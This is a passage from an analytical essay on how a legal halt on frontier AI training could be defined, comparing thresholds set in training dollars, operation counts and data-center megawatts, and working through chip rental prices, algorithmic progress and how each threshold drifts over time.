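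Reinforcement learning also makes cost and operation counts diverge. Much of the training time goes to generating answers to be scored, and chips run at low utilization during that work. If utilization is half that of pre-training, $100 million pays for half as many operations. A dollar threshold is therefore stricter than an operation threshold for developers who rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Whether that is desirable depends on how much capability each operation adds during reinforcement learning, which can't be determined from cost or operation counts.

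Experiments are a bigger problem. Three companies put less than half of their research computing into the final runs of models they released, according to estimates in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest went to experiments, basic research, unreleased models, and synthetic data, which is training data generated by other models.

| Company | Research computing in a year | Share spent on final runs |
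|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Both would exceed a $100 million threshold that counted all research computing. But Z.ai's final training runs cost about $27 million in total, and MiniMax's about $32 million, so none of their models would come near the threshold if it counted only each model's final run.

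The figure for OpenAI is less certain. Epoch AI took it from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors in 2024, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch could not tell how OpenAI separated training from research, so it added the two together. It assumed two years and so counted $2 billion of research spending. If it had assumed three years, the total would have been $6 billion, and final runs would have made up 8% of it.

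These ratios imply that total research computing is 4 to 10 times the cost of final runs. Cottier and colleagues used a smaller factor of 1.2 to 4, but the two aren't directly comparable. Theirs was meant to cover the development of one model, while a company's total includes work on future models and failed ideas. A rule that counted experiments would have to assign each one to a model. If an experiment informed three models, the developer could count it toward one of them, split it among all three, or call it general research and count it toward none.

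Even in routine work, a rule based on training cost would have to settle whether trials with rejected settings count as training the model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, describes a fine-tuning stage in which the team tried four learning rates (settings for how far each step adjusts the model). Each trial ran on 256 chips for 36 hours, so the four used about 37,000 chip-hours in total. The team reported elapsed time because it considered a single dollar figure too unrepresentative, but added that the model would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

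Even in a small project, exploratory experiments can use more computing time than the reported ones. *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on model design, used about 3,700 chip-hours on its main reported experiments and about 7,000 on exploratory ones left out of the main paper.

There is a good argument for basing a halt on the cost of the final run alone, including reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works from the leading companies could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. A threshold based on full development cost might therefore stop the company that found the method but not the one that copied it. Counting only the final run treats both alike if their final runs are similar. However, it leaves out synthetic data produced before that run, on which a developer can spend heavily.

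### Who can see the money?

The developer has the most information about a model's training cost. It can forecast the total chip-hours beforehand and log them during training. But even the developer needs rules for dividing the cost of a shared cluster among its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" in its stock-market prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

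Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and internal use. These are company totals, and Anthropic does not disclose how it divides the spending among training, research and serving customers. Anyone applying a cost threshold to one model would need much more detailed records than investors get in the prospectus.

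The filing can also be used to check outside estimates. Epoch AI had used press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 computing costs at $6.8 billion, with $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for serving customers. The prospectus gives $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The estimate was only 7% too low, though the categories may not match exactly. This comparison doesn't show how well outsiders can estimate the cost of a single model.

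In 2024, Microsoft's sales records would have covered nearly all of OpenAI's computing, because OpenAI owned few chips and used Microsoft's data centers. Anthropic, by contrast, has contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda, and leases more chips through Broadcom. A regulator would have to collect records from all of these suppliers and then work out which chips had trained which model.

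A seller's records can also become public before the buyer's. A SpaceX filing revealed a contract under which Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor newsletter.

An auditor can compare a developer's accounts with contracts, invoices and bank records. But an ordinary audit covers a company's finances for a year, so a cost trigger would need a separate audit of each model. The results of ordinary audits may also stay private. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron and that the Financial Times verified them.

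Tax authorities can demand similar records, but a tax return reports annual deductions for the whole company and arrives after the year has ended. Tax rules also often let companies write off equipment faster than it loses value. The depreciation on a return would then differ from the amortized cost in Cottier and colleagues' formula, even if both were correct.

Outside analysts depend on whatever information becomes public. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, for example, cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Estimates for individual models are much more uncertain. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion.

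Every value in that ninefold range is above $100 million, so an analyst could still tell that GPT-4.5 was above the line. The same goes for Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at $490 million. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, reports from Epoch's data that by July 2026 the most expensive run had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. That is about $400 million on the amortized definition, which gives the lowest figures. Outside estimates are therefore good enough for the leading models but poor for models near the line. Denain and Wu's range for MiniMax's Hailuo 02, for instance, is $5 million to $51 million, so an analyst could not tell whether it crossed a $10 million or $50 million line.

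### Is an operation count easier to check?

Training cost and FLOP count can both be calculated from the same record of chip-hours. Calculating the cost then requires only a market price per chip-hour. Calculating the FLOP count requires the chip's peak speed, which the manufacturer publishes, and its utilization, which the developer knows best.

Suppose a cloud company reports that a customer used 100 million H800-hours for one training run. At $2 per hour, the run cost $200 million. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15–35% for pre-training on these chips, which gives between 5.3×10^25 and 1.2×10^26 operations. From the chip-hours and the price, the company could tell that the run cost more than $100 million, but it could not tell whether the run used more than 10^26 operations.

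But if a developer publishes its model's design and the amount of training data, anyone can calculate the number of operations without knowing about the hardware. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) did this for DeepSeek-V3 and got 2.9×10^24 operations and 2.5 million chip-hours, about 10% below the chip-hours DeepSeek reported. It estimated the cost at $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, because it assumed a lower price for computing.

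Converting an operation count into dollars adds error. With Denain and Wu's ranges for utilization and price, 10^26 operations on H800s cost between $120 million and $560 million. Heim and Koessler estimated $70 million for H100s. A regulator who knew only that a run had used 10^26 operations could not tell whether it had cost more than $100 million.

| Observer | Cost | Operations | When |
|---|---|---|---|
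| Developer | Chip-hours, prices paid, experiments and staff | The full count | During training, with a forecast before it |
| Cloud provider | Chip-hours it sold and their price | A range, unless it knows the utilization | During training, for its own chips |
| Auditor | Contracts, invoices and asset values | The developer's logs, if given access | Usually after the year ends |
| Tax authority | Company-wide deductions and supporting records | Nothing in an ordinary return | After the year ends |
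| Outside analyst | Filings, leaks and estimates from hardware | A close estimate if the design and data are public | Usually after release |

If a developer rents its chips and keeps the details of its model secret, the cost of training is easier to check than the number of operations. The reverse is true if the developer publishes those details. If it owns its chips and publishes nothing, outsiders can check neither. The chip seller's records would show what the hardware cost, but not how long the developer used it to train any particular model.

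Timing matters more for a halt than for a reporting duty. A run on 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour costs $4.8 million a day and passes a $100 million threshold on day 21. Audited accounts and tax returns would arrive months too late. To stop the run at the threshold, a regulator would need chip-hour records every few days from the developer or its cloud provider. Checking an operation count starts with the same records.

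## How does a dollar line move as prices change?

A threshold set in dollars doesn't permit a fixed amount of training. The number of operations it allows is the dollar amount divided by the price of one operation. Developers rent chips by the hour, so that price depends on the rent and on how much work a chip does in an hour:

Operations allowed = (dollar line ÷ rent per chip-hour) × (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600)

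An H100 performs up to 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a number format that gives up some precision for speed. At 40% utilization, that is 2.85×10^18 operations an hour. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a $100 million line allows 50 million chip-hours, or 1.4×10^26 operations, while at $4 an hour the same line allows half as many operations.

Three things change what a fixed dollar line permits. General inflation reduces the line's real value. The price of computing changes how many operations each dollar buys. Algorithmic progress lets developers build a more capable model with the same number of operations.

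### Five years at current rates

AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45%, which implies inflation of about 3% a year.

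If a legislature raises a dollar line with consumer prices, as SB 1047 would have done, the line keeps its real value and the number of operations it allows grows by the full 49% a year. After five years it allows about 7.3 times as many operations (1.49^5), compared with 6.4 times without indexing. Inflation is therefore a minor part of the problem, and indexing makes the drift slightly worse.

The 49% is an average over very uneven years. Epoch AI found that price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. Over five years, a fixed dollar line would come to allow a third more operations at the slow rate and 32 times as many at the fast rate. Even within the 90% confidence interval for the average, 36% to 66% a year, it would allow anywhere from 4.7 to 12.6 times as many operations after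 five years.

The 49% leaves out the effect of switching to number formats with fewer bits. Epoch AI weights each operation by the number of bits in its format, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, while the American laws count each as one operation. Counted this way, a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can get up to twice as many operations per dollar, on top of the yearly gain.

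The cost of frontier training is growing much faster than a dollar line indexed to inflation would. Epoch AI estimates that training cost grows 3.5 times a year and training compute 5 times a year. After five years at those rates, the largest runs would cost about 525 times as much and use about 3,100 times as many operations. The cost trend can't continue that long from today's level, since even a $100 million run would grow into a $53 billion one. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) puts the limit for private companies in the tens of billions of dollars. But an indexed line would keep falling behind the frontier until spending on the largest runs grew no faster than inflation.

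| Quantity | Change per year | Change over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 3% | 15% higher |
| Operations that an indexed dollar line allows | ×1.49 | ×7.3 |
| Capability gained from each operation, in equivalent operations | ×2.7 | ×140 |
| Both of the last two together | ×4.0 | ×1,000 |
| Operations in frontier training runs | ×5 | ×3,100 |

On these figures, a developer spending $100 million five years from now could match a model that, with today's methods, would take 1,000 times as many operations as $100 million buys today. A FLOP threshold would loosen by a factor of 140 over the same period. The dollar line would loosen seven times more than that because computing also gets cheaper.

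### How fast do methods improve?

The 2.7 in the table comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools this estimate with others, which mostly agree. For image recognition, the compute needed halved every nine months, or fell 2.5-fold a year. With the effect of better hardware removed, the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, fell 3.2-fold a year.

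All of these estimates have wide error bars. Ho and colleagues' interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 6.3 to 1.8 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, but this is probably based on the same evidence, since the report cites a 2024 study and its range nearly matches Ho and colleagues' interval. After five years, an indexed dollar line would allow 235 times as much effective training if the rate is 2 times a year, and 57,000 times as much if it is 6. This uncertainty is far larger than the uncertainty about chip prices.

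Some direct comparisons suggest faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less training compute, and found that the compute needed fell by between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The paper calls the method quite unreliable because it had so few models to compare.

A more serious objection to using a single rate is that the gains depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold over a decade, or 2.3 times a year, compared with the 22,000-fold, or 2.7 times a year, that Ho and colleagues had found for the same period. For tiny runs of 10^16 operations, methods may have improved only 20-fold over the decade, less than the estimated 32-fold gain from hardware. At the scale of 2023's models, 72% of the gain (measured in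 logarithms) came from replacing older networks called LSTMs with transformers, the design behind current language models.

If progress comes mostly from rare changes like that one, a regulator can't keep a threshold matched to capability by lowering it a fixed percentage every year. The threshold would be too strict for several years and then suddenly much too loose.

### Rents rose in 2026

The price of renting computing rose over the past year, against the long-run trend. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), from a research firm that surveys chip renters and suppliers, reports that a one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of 38%. $100 million bought 1.7×10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic at the October price and 1.2×10^26 at the March price. A run of 1.4×10^26 operations would have cost $84 million in October and $115 million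 in March, so a $100 million line would have covered it only at the March price.

Most people in the industry had expected older chips to get cheaper as Blackwell arrived. Prices rose instead, which SemiAnalysis attributes to demand from coding agents, image and video generators, and openly available models, and to tight supply. Memory prices rose sharply in January. Server makers then raised their prices by much more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centers. AI companies also renewed contracts on old clusters that would otherwise have returned to the market.

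Rents for newer chips rose even more. Between January and October 2026, rents rose 160% for the H200 (an H100 with more memory) and 120% for the Blackwell B200, compared with 35% for the H100, according to figures from the data company Ornn that Andreessen Horowitz published and Asianet Newsable reported. The investor Tunguz reported that the B200's price on Ornn's index rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 15 million B200 chip-hours at 40% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, so the cost of the same run rose from $36 million to $76 million in those six weeks.

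A test based on cloud prices therefore became stricter after hardware had become much better value. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on GB200s, a Blackwell product, in late 2025 bought 1.76 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s, and the later GB300 offered 2.33 times as much. However, Epoch AI's data barely overlap with the cloud price data. They end in December 2025, just before the server markups, so a test based on purchase prices may also have become stricter in 2026.

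The rise looks smaller against the H100's full price history. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 in the first half of 2023, $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026. A $100 million line would have allowed about 80% more compute after a little over two years, then lost more than half of that gain in the next six months. A developer planning a run a year ahead could not have known whether the run would cross the line.

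### Which price would the law use?

SB 1047 referred to "average market prices of cloud compute", which assumes that a single average exists. CF Benchmarks (2026), which publishes reference prices, wrote in a guide to its own H100 index that no single transparent reference price for renting this capacity is widely established.

A regulator would have to choose which price measure to use, and two October 2026 figures show how much the choice matters. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals from neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, stood at $2.74 an hour. The median advertised price was $3.53, based on 36 listings from 34 providers. EconoTimes cautions that the two can't be compared directly because they use different data and cover different periods.

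A developer needs about 35 million H100-hours to perform 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. The run costs $96 million at the first index's price and $124 million at the second's, so a $100 million line covers it only under the second index. The next table repeats the calculation for 16-bit arithmetic, which halves the chip's speed, and for the B200. The B200 prices are from the data company Silicon Data in August 2026, as reported in World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026).

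| Chip and format | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Rent per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit | 35 million | $2.74 | $96 million |
| H100, 8-bit | 35 million | $3.53 | $124 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 70 million | $2.74 | $192 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 70 million | $3.53 | $248 million |
| B200, 8-bit | 15 million | $5.50–5.80 | $85–90 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 31 million | $5.50–5.80 | $170–179 million |

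The number format matters more than the index, since every 16-bit run costs well over $100 million whichever index is used. But the table understates the cost of 8-bit training because it assumes 40% utilization in both formats. DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy calculation in 8-bit, and its published chip-hours imply it reached only about 15% of the chips' 8-bit peak. At that utilization, 10^26 operations would take 94 million H100-hours and cost $256 million at the lower price.

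The choice of chip can also decide whether a dollar line covers a run. World Journal reports that Silicon Data put the H100's rental price at nearly $3 in August. At that price, the 8-bit run would cost up to $105 million, compared with $85–90 million on B200s. With H100s renting at $3, the B200 is at least 14% cheaper per operation, while purchase prices for the closely related GB200 imply a saving of 43%. In a shortage, cloud companies can keep much of the benefit of better hardware, so a test based on cloud prices measures their margins as well as the cost of training.

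Even two price series from the same firm can move in opposite directions. SemiAnalysis's one-year contract price rose 38% while its composite index for the H100 fell from $2.84 to $2.80. The composite combines contract surveys with prices collected from cloud companies and marketplaces, and gives the largest cloud companies more weight. For the B200, Ornn's index more than doubled during 2026, while Silicon Data's price rose from just under $5 in January to $5.50–5.80 in August.

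New York's 2025 text specified "published" prices, but SemiAnalysis warns that posted prices often change only after the contract market has moved, and that most rentals are under private contracts of six months or longer. During the worst of the shortage, on-demand chips were sold out, so a price could be listed even though nobody could rent at it. A statute could avoid most disputes over which price to use by naming an index, a contract length and a date, but it would then have to rely on the private company that runs the index.

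### A forecast from 2024, two years on

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposed making developers get government approval before training the largest models. It predicted that the cost of training a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. The forecast came from Scharre, who estimated that the cost of any given level of capability falls roughly 1,000-fold in five years.

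If the cost falls from $150 million to $1 million in four years, it drops by a factor of 3.5 each year and should be about $12 million now. Nobody has measured the actual cost, but the rates above allow a rough check. If methods improved 2.7-fold a year, matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations now takes about 1.4×10^25 operations. On H100s at $2.74 an hour, that costs $27 million in 16-bit arithmetic or $13 million in 8-bit.

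The cost is therefore roughly on the forecast schedule for a developer that has switched to 8-bit arithmetic and uses it efficiently, and about a factor of two behind for one that hasn't. Rental prices contributed nothing to this progress, since one-year H100 contracts cost $2.15–2.45 in the third quarter of 2024 and $2.10–2.70 in April 2026. If rents stay where they are and methods keep improving at the same rate, the cost in late 2028 will be $2–4 million. Reaching $1 million by then would require either cheaper chips or faster progress in methods.

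Like Heim and Koessler, *Certified Safe* gave reasons both to lower and to raise a threshold over time. It also warned that a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would soon cover anyone with a few chips. That doesn't follow from the forecast, because the $1 million is the price of matching a capability with fewer operations, and a model trained that way would fall below the threshold. A single H100 would need about 4,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and Scharre expected a run of that size to keep costing tens of millions of dollars through the 2020s.

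### Why a halt and a startup exemption need opposite drift

A startup exemption should keep covering companies of the same size, and a dollar line indexed to inflation is well suited to this. A company that can spend only $20 million remains exempt even as falling computing prices let it run more operations.

A FLOP threshold, by contrast, covers cheaper runs as prices fall. If compute per dollar grows 49% a year, a run of 10^26 operations that costs $96 million today would cost $13 million in five years, and the company with $20 million would be covered. The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

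A halt is meant to limit how capable a model developers can lawfully train. To hold that limit constant at the rates in the first table, a legislature would have to divide its dollar line by four every year. A line of $100 million would become $25 million after one year, $6 million after two and about $96,000 after five. That is less than the price of four H100s, so by then the regulator would be supervising anyone with a few chips. A FLOP threshold would also have to fall, but only by a factor of 2.7 a year.

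If the line stays at $100 million and developers train right up to it, effective training compute (operations adjusted for better methods) would grow 4-fold a year. It would grow 2.7-fold under a fixed FLOP threshold and about 13-fold at the frontier without a halt. These rates equal 2.0, 1.4 and 3.7 doublings a year, so a fixed dollar line would slow development by a little under half compared with no halt. It would also permit today's largest models after about 14 months, when $100 million would buy the equivalent of Grok 4's $490 million run.

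These rates come from a period without a halt, and a halt could change them in either direction. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that a large part of algorithmic progress depends on scaling up, so methods might improve more slowly once training runs stopped growing. But a halt would also reduce demand for chips. If rental prices fell as a result, a dollar line based on cloud prices would allow more compute just as the halt began to work, while a FLOP threshold would still allow the same amount.

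Not every regulator would want to hold capability constant. Scharre argued that there may be no need to lower the threshold if society learns to protect itself against models trained with 10^26 operations. He also saw a case for deliberately leaving it fixed. If frontier models reached 10^28 operations in the late 2020s, better methods would take about another five years to let anyone match them with 10^26. A fixed dollar line would provide a shorter delay, since developers could also use cheaper chips. At a combined gain of 4-fold a year, a 100-fold gap closes in 3.3 years.

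A legislature could remove the extra drift by indexing the dollar amount to the price of computing, so that the line falls as operations get cheaper. But the line would then allow a constant number of operations, as a FLOP threshold already does. The regulator would also have to choose a price index, and the two H100 prices from October 2026 differ by 29%.

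## How much training can a megawatt support?

Converting megawatts into operations doesn't require a price index. It takes four engineering figures (the building's PUE, the power each chip needs, the chip's peak speed and its utilization) and the length of the run:

Chips = facility power ÷ PUE ÷ IT power per chip

Operations = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

### From the grid connection to the chip

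Less than half of the electricity entering an AI data center reaches the chips. According to Epoch AI's figures for a site with GB200s, each watt at the chip requires another 0.53 watts for the rest of the server, such as ordinary processors and storage. Switches and management computers add 14% to that, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 40% to the resulting total. The site therefore needs 2.44 watts for every watt at the chip (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4).

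SemiAnalysis lists the GB200's power as 1,200 watts per chip, or 2.09 kW of IT power with the server and network overheads. For H100s, *Power, Cooling & Energy*, an online tutorial, gives 10.2 kW for a server with eight chips. That is 1.28 kW per chip, or 1.45 kW with the same 14% for networking. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1, the data center that xAI (now SpaceXAI) opened in Memphis in 2024, is similar, at 139 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.39 kW per chip.

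The calculation below uses a PUE of 1.3, which the Uptime Institute assumes for sites running generative AI (its global average for data centers is about 1.6). Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses peak-load ratios of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Peak load is the right basis for a rule about capacity because cooling takes the most power on hot days.

In 8-bit arithmetic, the H100 runs at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, and SemiAnalysis gives 5,000 trillion for the GB200. NVIDIA's specifications seem to show twice that, at 720 quadrillion for a rack of 72 chips, or 10,000 trillion per chip. But chip makers often quote speeds that rely on sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the numbers in a calculation. According to Epoch AI, most frontier training doesn't use it. A regulator who used NVIDIA's figure would therefore overstate a site's training capacity by a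 factor of two.

The 40% utilization is again an assumption, well above the roughly 15% that DeepSeek-V3 reached. The run lasts 100 days, within the range Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5.

| Facility power | Chip | Number of chips | Operations in 100 days | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | H100 | 10,600 | 0.7×10^26 | 138 |
| 20 MW | GB200 | 7,400 | 1.3×10^26 | 79 |
| 100 MW | H100 | 53,000 | 3.6×10^26 | 28 |
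| 100 MW | GB200 | 37,000 | 6.4×10^26 | 16 |

Replacing the H100s in a 20 MW building with GB200s raises the total for a 100-day training run above 10^26 operations without any change to the grid connection. The newer chips do about 75% more computing per watt of IT power. Most of that gain comes from the chip itself, which is 47% more efficient, and the rest comes from servers that use less power on everything else.

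Cooling has too small an effect to change which site passes 10^26 operations. Even if every watt went to the computing equipment, the H100 site would reach only 0.94×10^26 operations, and the GB200 site would still pass 10^26 with a PUE of 1.44. A law would still have to specify either IT power or facility power, because 20 MW of IT power supports 30% more training than 20 MW of facility power.

Utilization can change whether a site reaches 10^26 FLOP. The GB200 site falls short if its utilization is below about 31%, and the H100 site passes the threshold if its utilization is above 55%. At DeepSeek's 15% utilization, the GB200 site would need 210 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

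NVIDIA's next chips, called Rubin, will again increase the amount of training a megawatt can support. NVIDIA advertises that 100 MW can power 40,000 of them, with a combined speed of 700 quintillion 8-bit operations per second. Scaled down to 20 MW, that is 4.8×10^26 operations in 100 days, nearly four times the GB200 result.

This claim looks optimistic. It allows 2.5 kW per chip for everything on the site, but Hashrate Index puts a 72-chip Rubin rack at 190–230 kW, which is 2.6–3.2 kW per chip before cooling. NVIDIA may be assuming the racks run below their full rating. With the rack figures and the same overheads as before, 20 MW supports 2.6–3.1×10^26 operations, still at least twice the GB200 result.

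### Power limits the rate of training

The largest known data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, also in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilization, the whole site could perform 10^26 operations in about 23 hours.

In practice, a run that large would probably take longer. Each training step depends on the one before it, and synchronizing so many chips usually lowers utilization. Epoch AI also cautions that a data center may not work as a single training cluster even if a network links all its servers, and it lists three companies as users of Colossus 2.

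A much smaller site can reach the same total by running longer. With GB200s, a 10 MW site can perform 10^26 operations in 157 days, and a 4.3 MW site can do so in a year. A power limit therefore limits how fast a developer can train, but it limits the total only if the law also restricts how long a run may last. A developer can also keep training under the limit year after year. With 20 MW of GB200s, it could perform 4.6×10^26 operations in the first year of a halt and the same number again in the second.

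The drawback of a long run is that it misses improvements in methods made after it starts. If methods improve 2.7-fold a year, a developer that spends a year on one run could have matched the resulting model with 37% as many operations by waiting until the end of that year to train. Competition normally discourages such long runs, but this pressure would be weaker under a halt because rivals would face the same limit.

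Developers already seem to get more training from each megawatt than better chips alone can explain. The power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, according to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, while training compute has grown fivefold a year. If chips become 40% more efficient each year, the extra power and better chips together account for a factor of 2.8, which leaves a factor of 1.8 unexplained. Epoch AI lists longer training among the causes of compute growth, and the switch to 8-bit arithmetic probably contributed too. The growth rates come from different periods, so the factor of 1.8 is very rough.

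A power limit has the advantage that it can take effect much earlier than a limit on operations or cost. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so a regulator could refuse permission long before the chips started running and operations began to accumulate.

A legislature could also limit the rate of training directly, in FLOP/s. SB 1047 used a threshold of 10^20 operations per second to define the clusters whose operators had to check on their customers. At peak 8-bit speed, a cluster needs about 95 MW of facility power to reach that threshold with H100s, but 54 MW with GB200s. A FLOP/s limit would treat the two clusters alike, though anyone checking compliance would have to know which chips they contained.

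### Would a line in gigawatt-hours work better?

An energy threshold would apply to the whole run, so stretching the run out wouldn't help a developer avoid it. On the assumptions above, 10^26 operations take about 66 GWh with H100s and 38 GWh with GB200s. A 50 GWh threshold would therefore cover the H100 run but not the GB200 run, although both use the same number of operations.

These figures assume that the equipment always draws its full rated power. It rarely does, so actual consumption would be somewhat lower. Low utilization, however, would raise consumption by making the run longer. At 15% utilization, the H100 run would use up to 177 GWh and the GB200 run up to 101 GWh.

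The energy total also depends on the building. Google's data centers averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The H100 run would use 56 GWh at that ratio and 82 GWh at the global average of 1.6, so a 70 GWh threshold would catch only the developer with worse cooling. Counting only IT energy removes this difference. The run then counts as 51 GWh on H100s in either building, and 29 GWh on GB200s.

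The bigger difficulty is deciding which energy belongs to a training run. An electricity meter records everything the site consumes. Colossus 2 has an estimated 946 MW of IT power, so at full load it would use 29 GWh in about 31 hours whether its chips were training a model or running models for customers. A regulator could enforce an energy threshold for one model only with records of which chips worked on it and when, and the same records would also give the operation count.

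A simpler rule could limit a site's total energy each year, but this would in effect limit its average power. An annual limit of 38 GWh, for example, equals an average draw of 4.3 MW. That limit would prevent a 10^26 run on GB200s, but it would also apply to many data centers that do no training.

### How quickly does a megawatt line loosen?

The record for power at a single data center has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI. The record for computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. The ratio of computing growth to power growth suggests that computing per watt improves by about 43% a year.

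The 43% figure is uncertain. Epoch AI fitted the power trend to only six record-setting events, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.7 times a year. When it varied the data on computing capacity to test for errors, its growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. Epoch AI also derives most sites' computing capacity from their power and the efficiency of the chips it thinks they hold, so the 43% partly reflects assumptions about chips.

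The two Colossus sites offer a better check because their owner disclosed the types and numbers of chips. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt in September 2024, and Colossus 2 has about 1,590 now, an improvement of 44% a year. But the GB200 figures above allow only about 1,200, so Epoch AI may have underestimated the power of Colossus 2 or overestimated its computing capacity. At 1,200, the improvement would be 27% a year.

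Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found a similar rate by comparing the chips alone. The energy efficiency of the leading chips in 16-bit arithmetic had doubled every two years. This estimate excludes servers and cooling, so it does not count the savings there that account for part of the GB200's advantage.

Computing per watt improves more slowly across a company's whole fleet of data centers than at its newest sites, because the company keeps its older chips running. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its computing per watt therefore grew about 33% a year.

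The next table compares a power threshold with the two thresholds from the previous section, assuming the 43% rate and the same 2.7-fold yearly improvement in methods.

| Fixed line | Operations allowed after five years | Effective training allowed after five years | Yearly cut needed to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP count | Unchanged | ×140 | Divide by 2.7 |
| Power, for runs of equal length | ×6.0 | ×860 | Divide by 3.9 |
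| Dollars, indexed to inflation | ×7.3 | ×1,000 | Divide by 4.0 |

A power limit loosens almost as fast as a cost limit, since cheaper and more efficient computing largely come from the same new chips. To keep a 20 MW limit equally strict for five years, a legislature would have to lower it to about 23 kW, enough for a dozen H100s.

The cost and power thresholds differ more from month to month. Rising rental prices made a threshold based on cloud prices stricter in 2026, but a chip shortage doesn't change how many operations a megawatt supports. A power threshold allows more computation each time a site installs a new generation of chips. Operators can install them in an existing building, so a site that was legal when it opened can become much more capable without drawing more power.

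Sites with the same power can also differ widely in computing capacity at any one time. In January 2026, Google's New Albany data center and Meta's Prometheus each had an estimated 339 MW of IT power, but about 210,000 and 410,000 H100-equivalents respectively. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first at about 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2, but New Carlisle doesn't have the most computing capacity.

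The gap is also large for Chinese chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Its IT power was 150 MW in February 2026, or 16% of Colossus 2's. An international agreement with a single limit in megawatts would therefore allow American developers more than twice as much computing as a Chinese company using such chips.

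### What is the power for?

The same chips can train a model, run a finished one for customers, or do unrelated work for whoever rents them. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message. At that rate, a 20 MW site could answer about 33 million messages an hour or use the same electricity for training.

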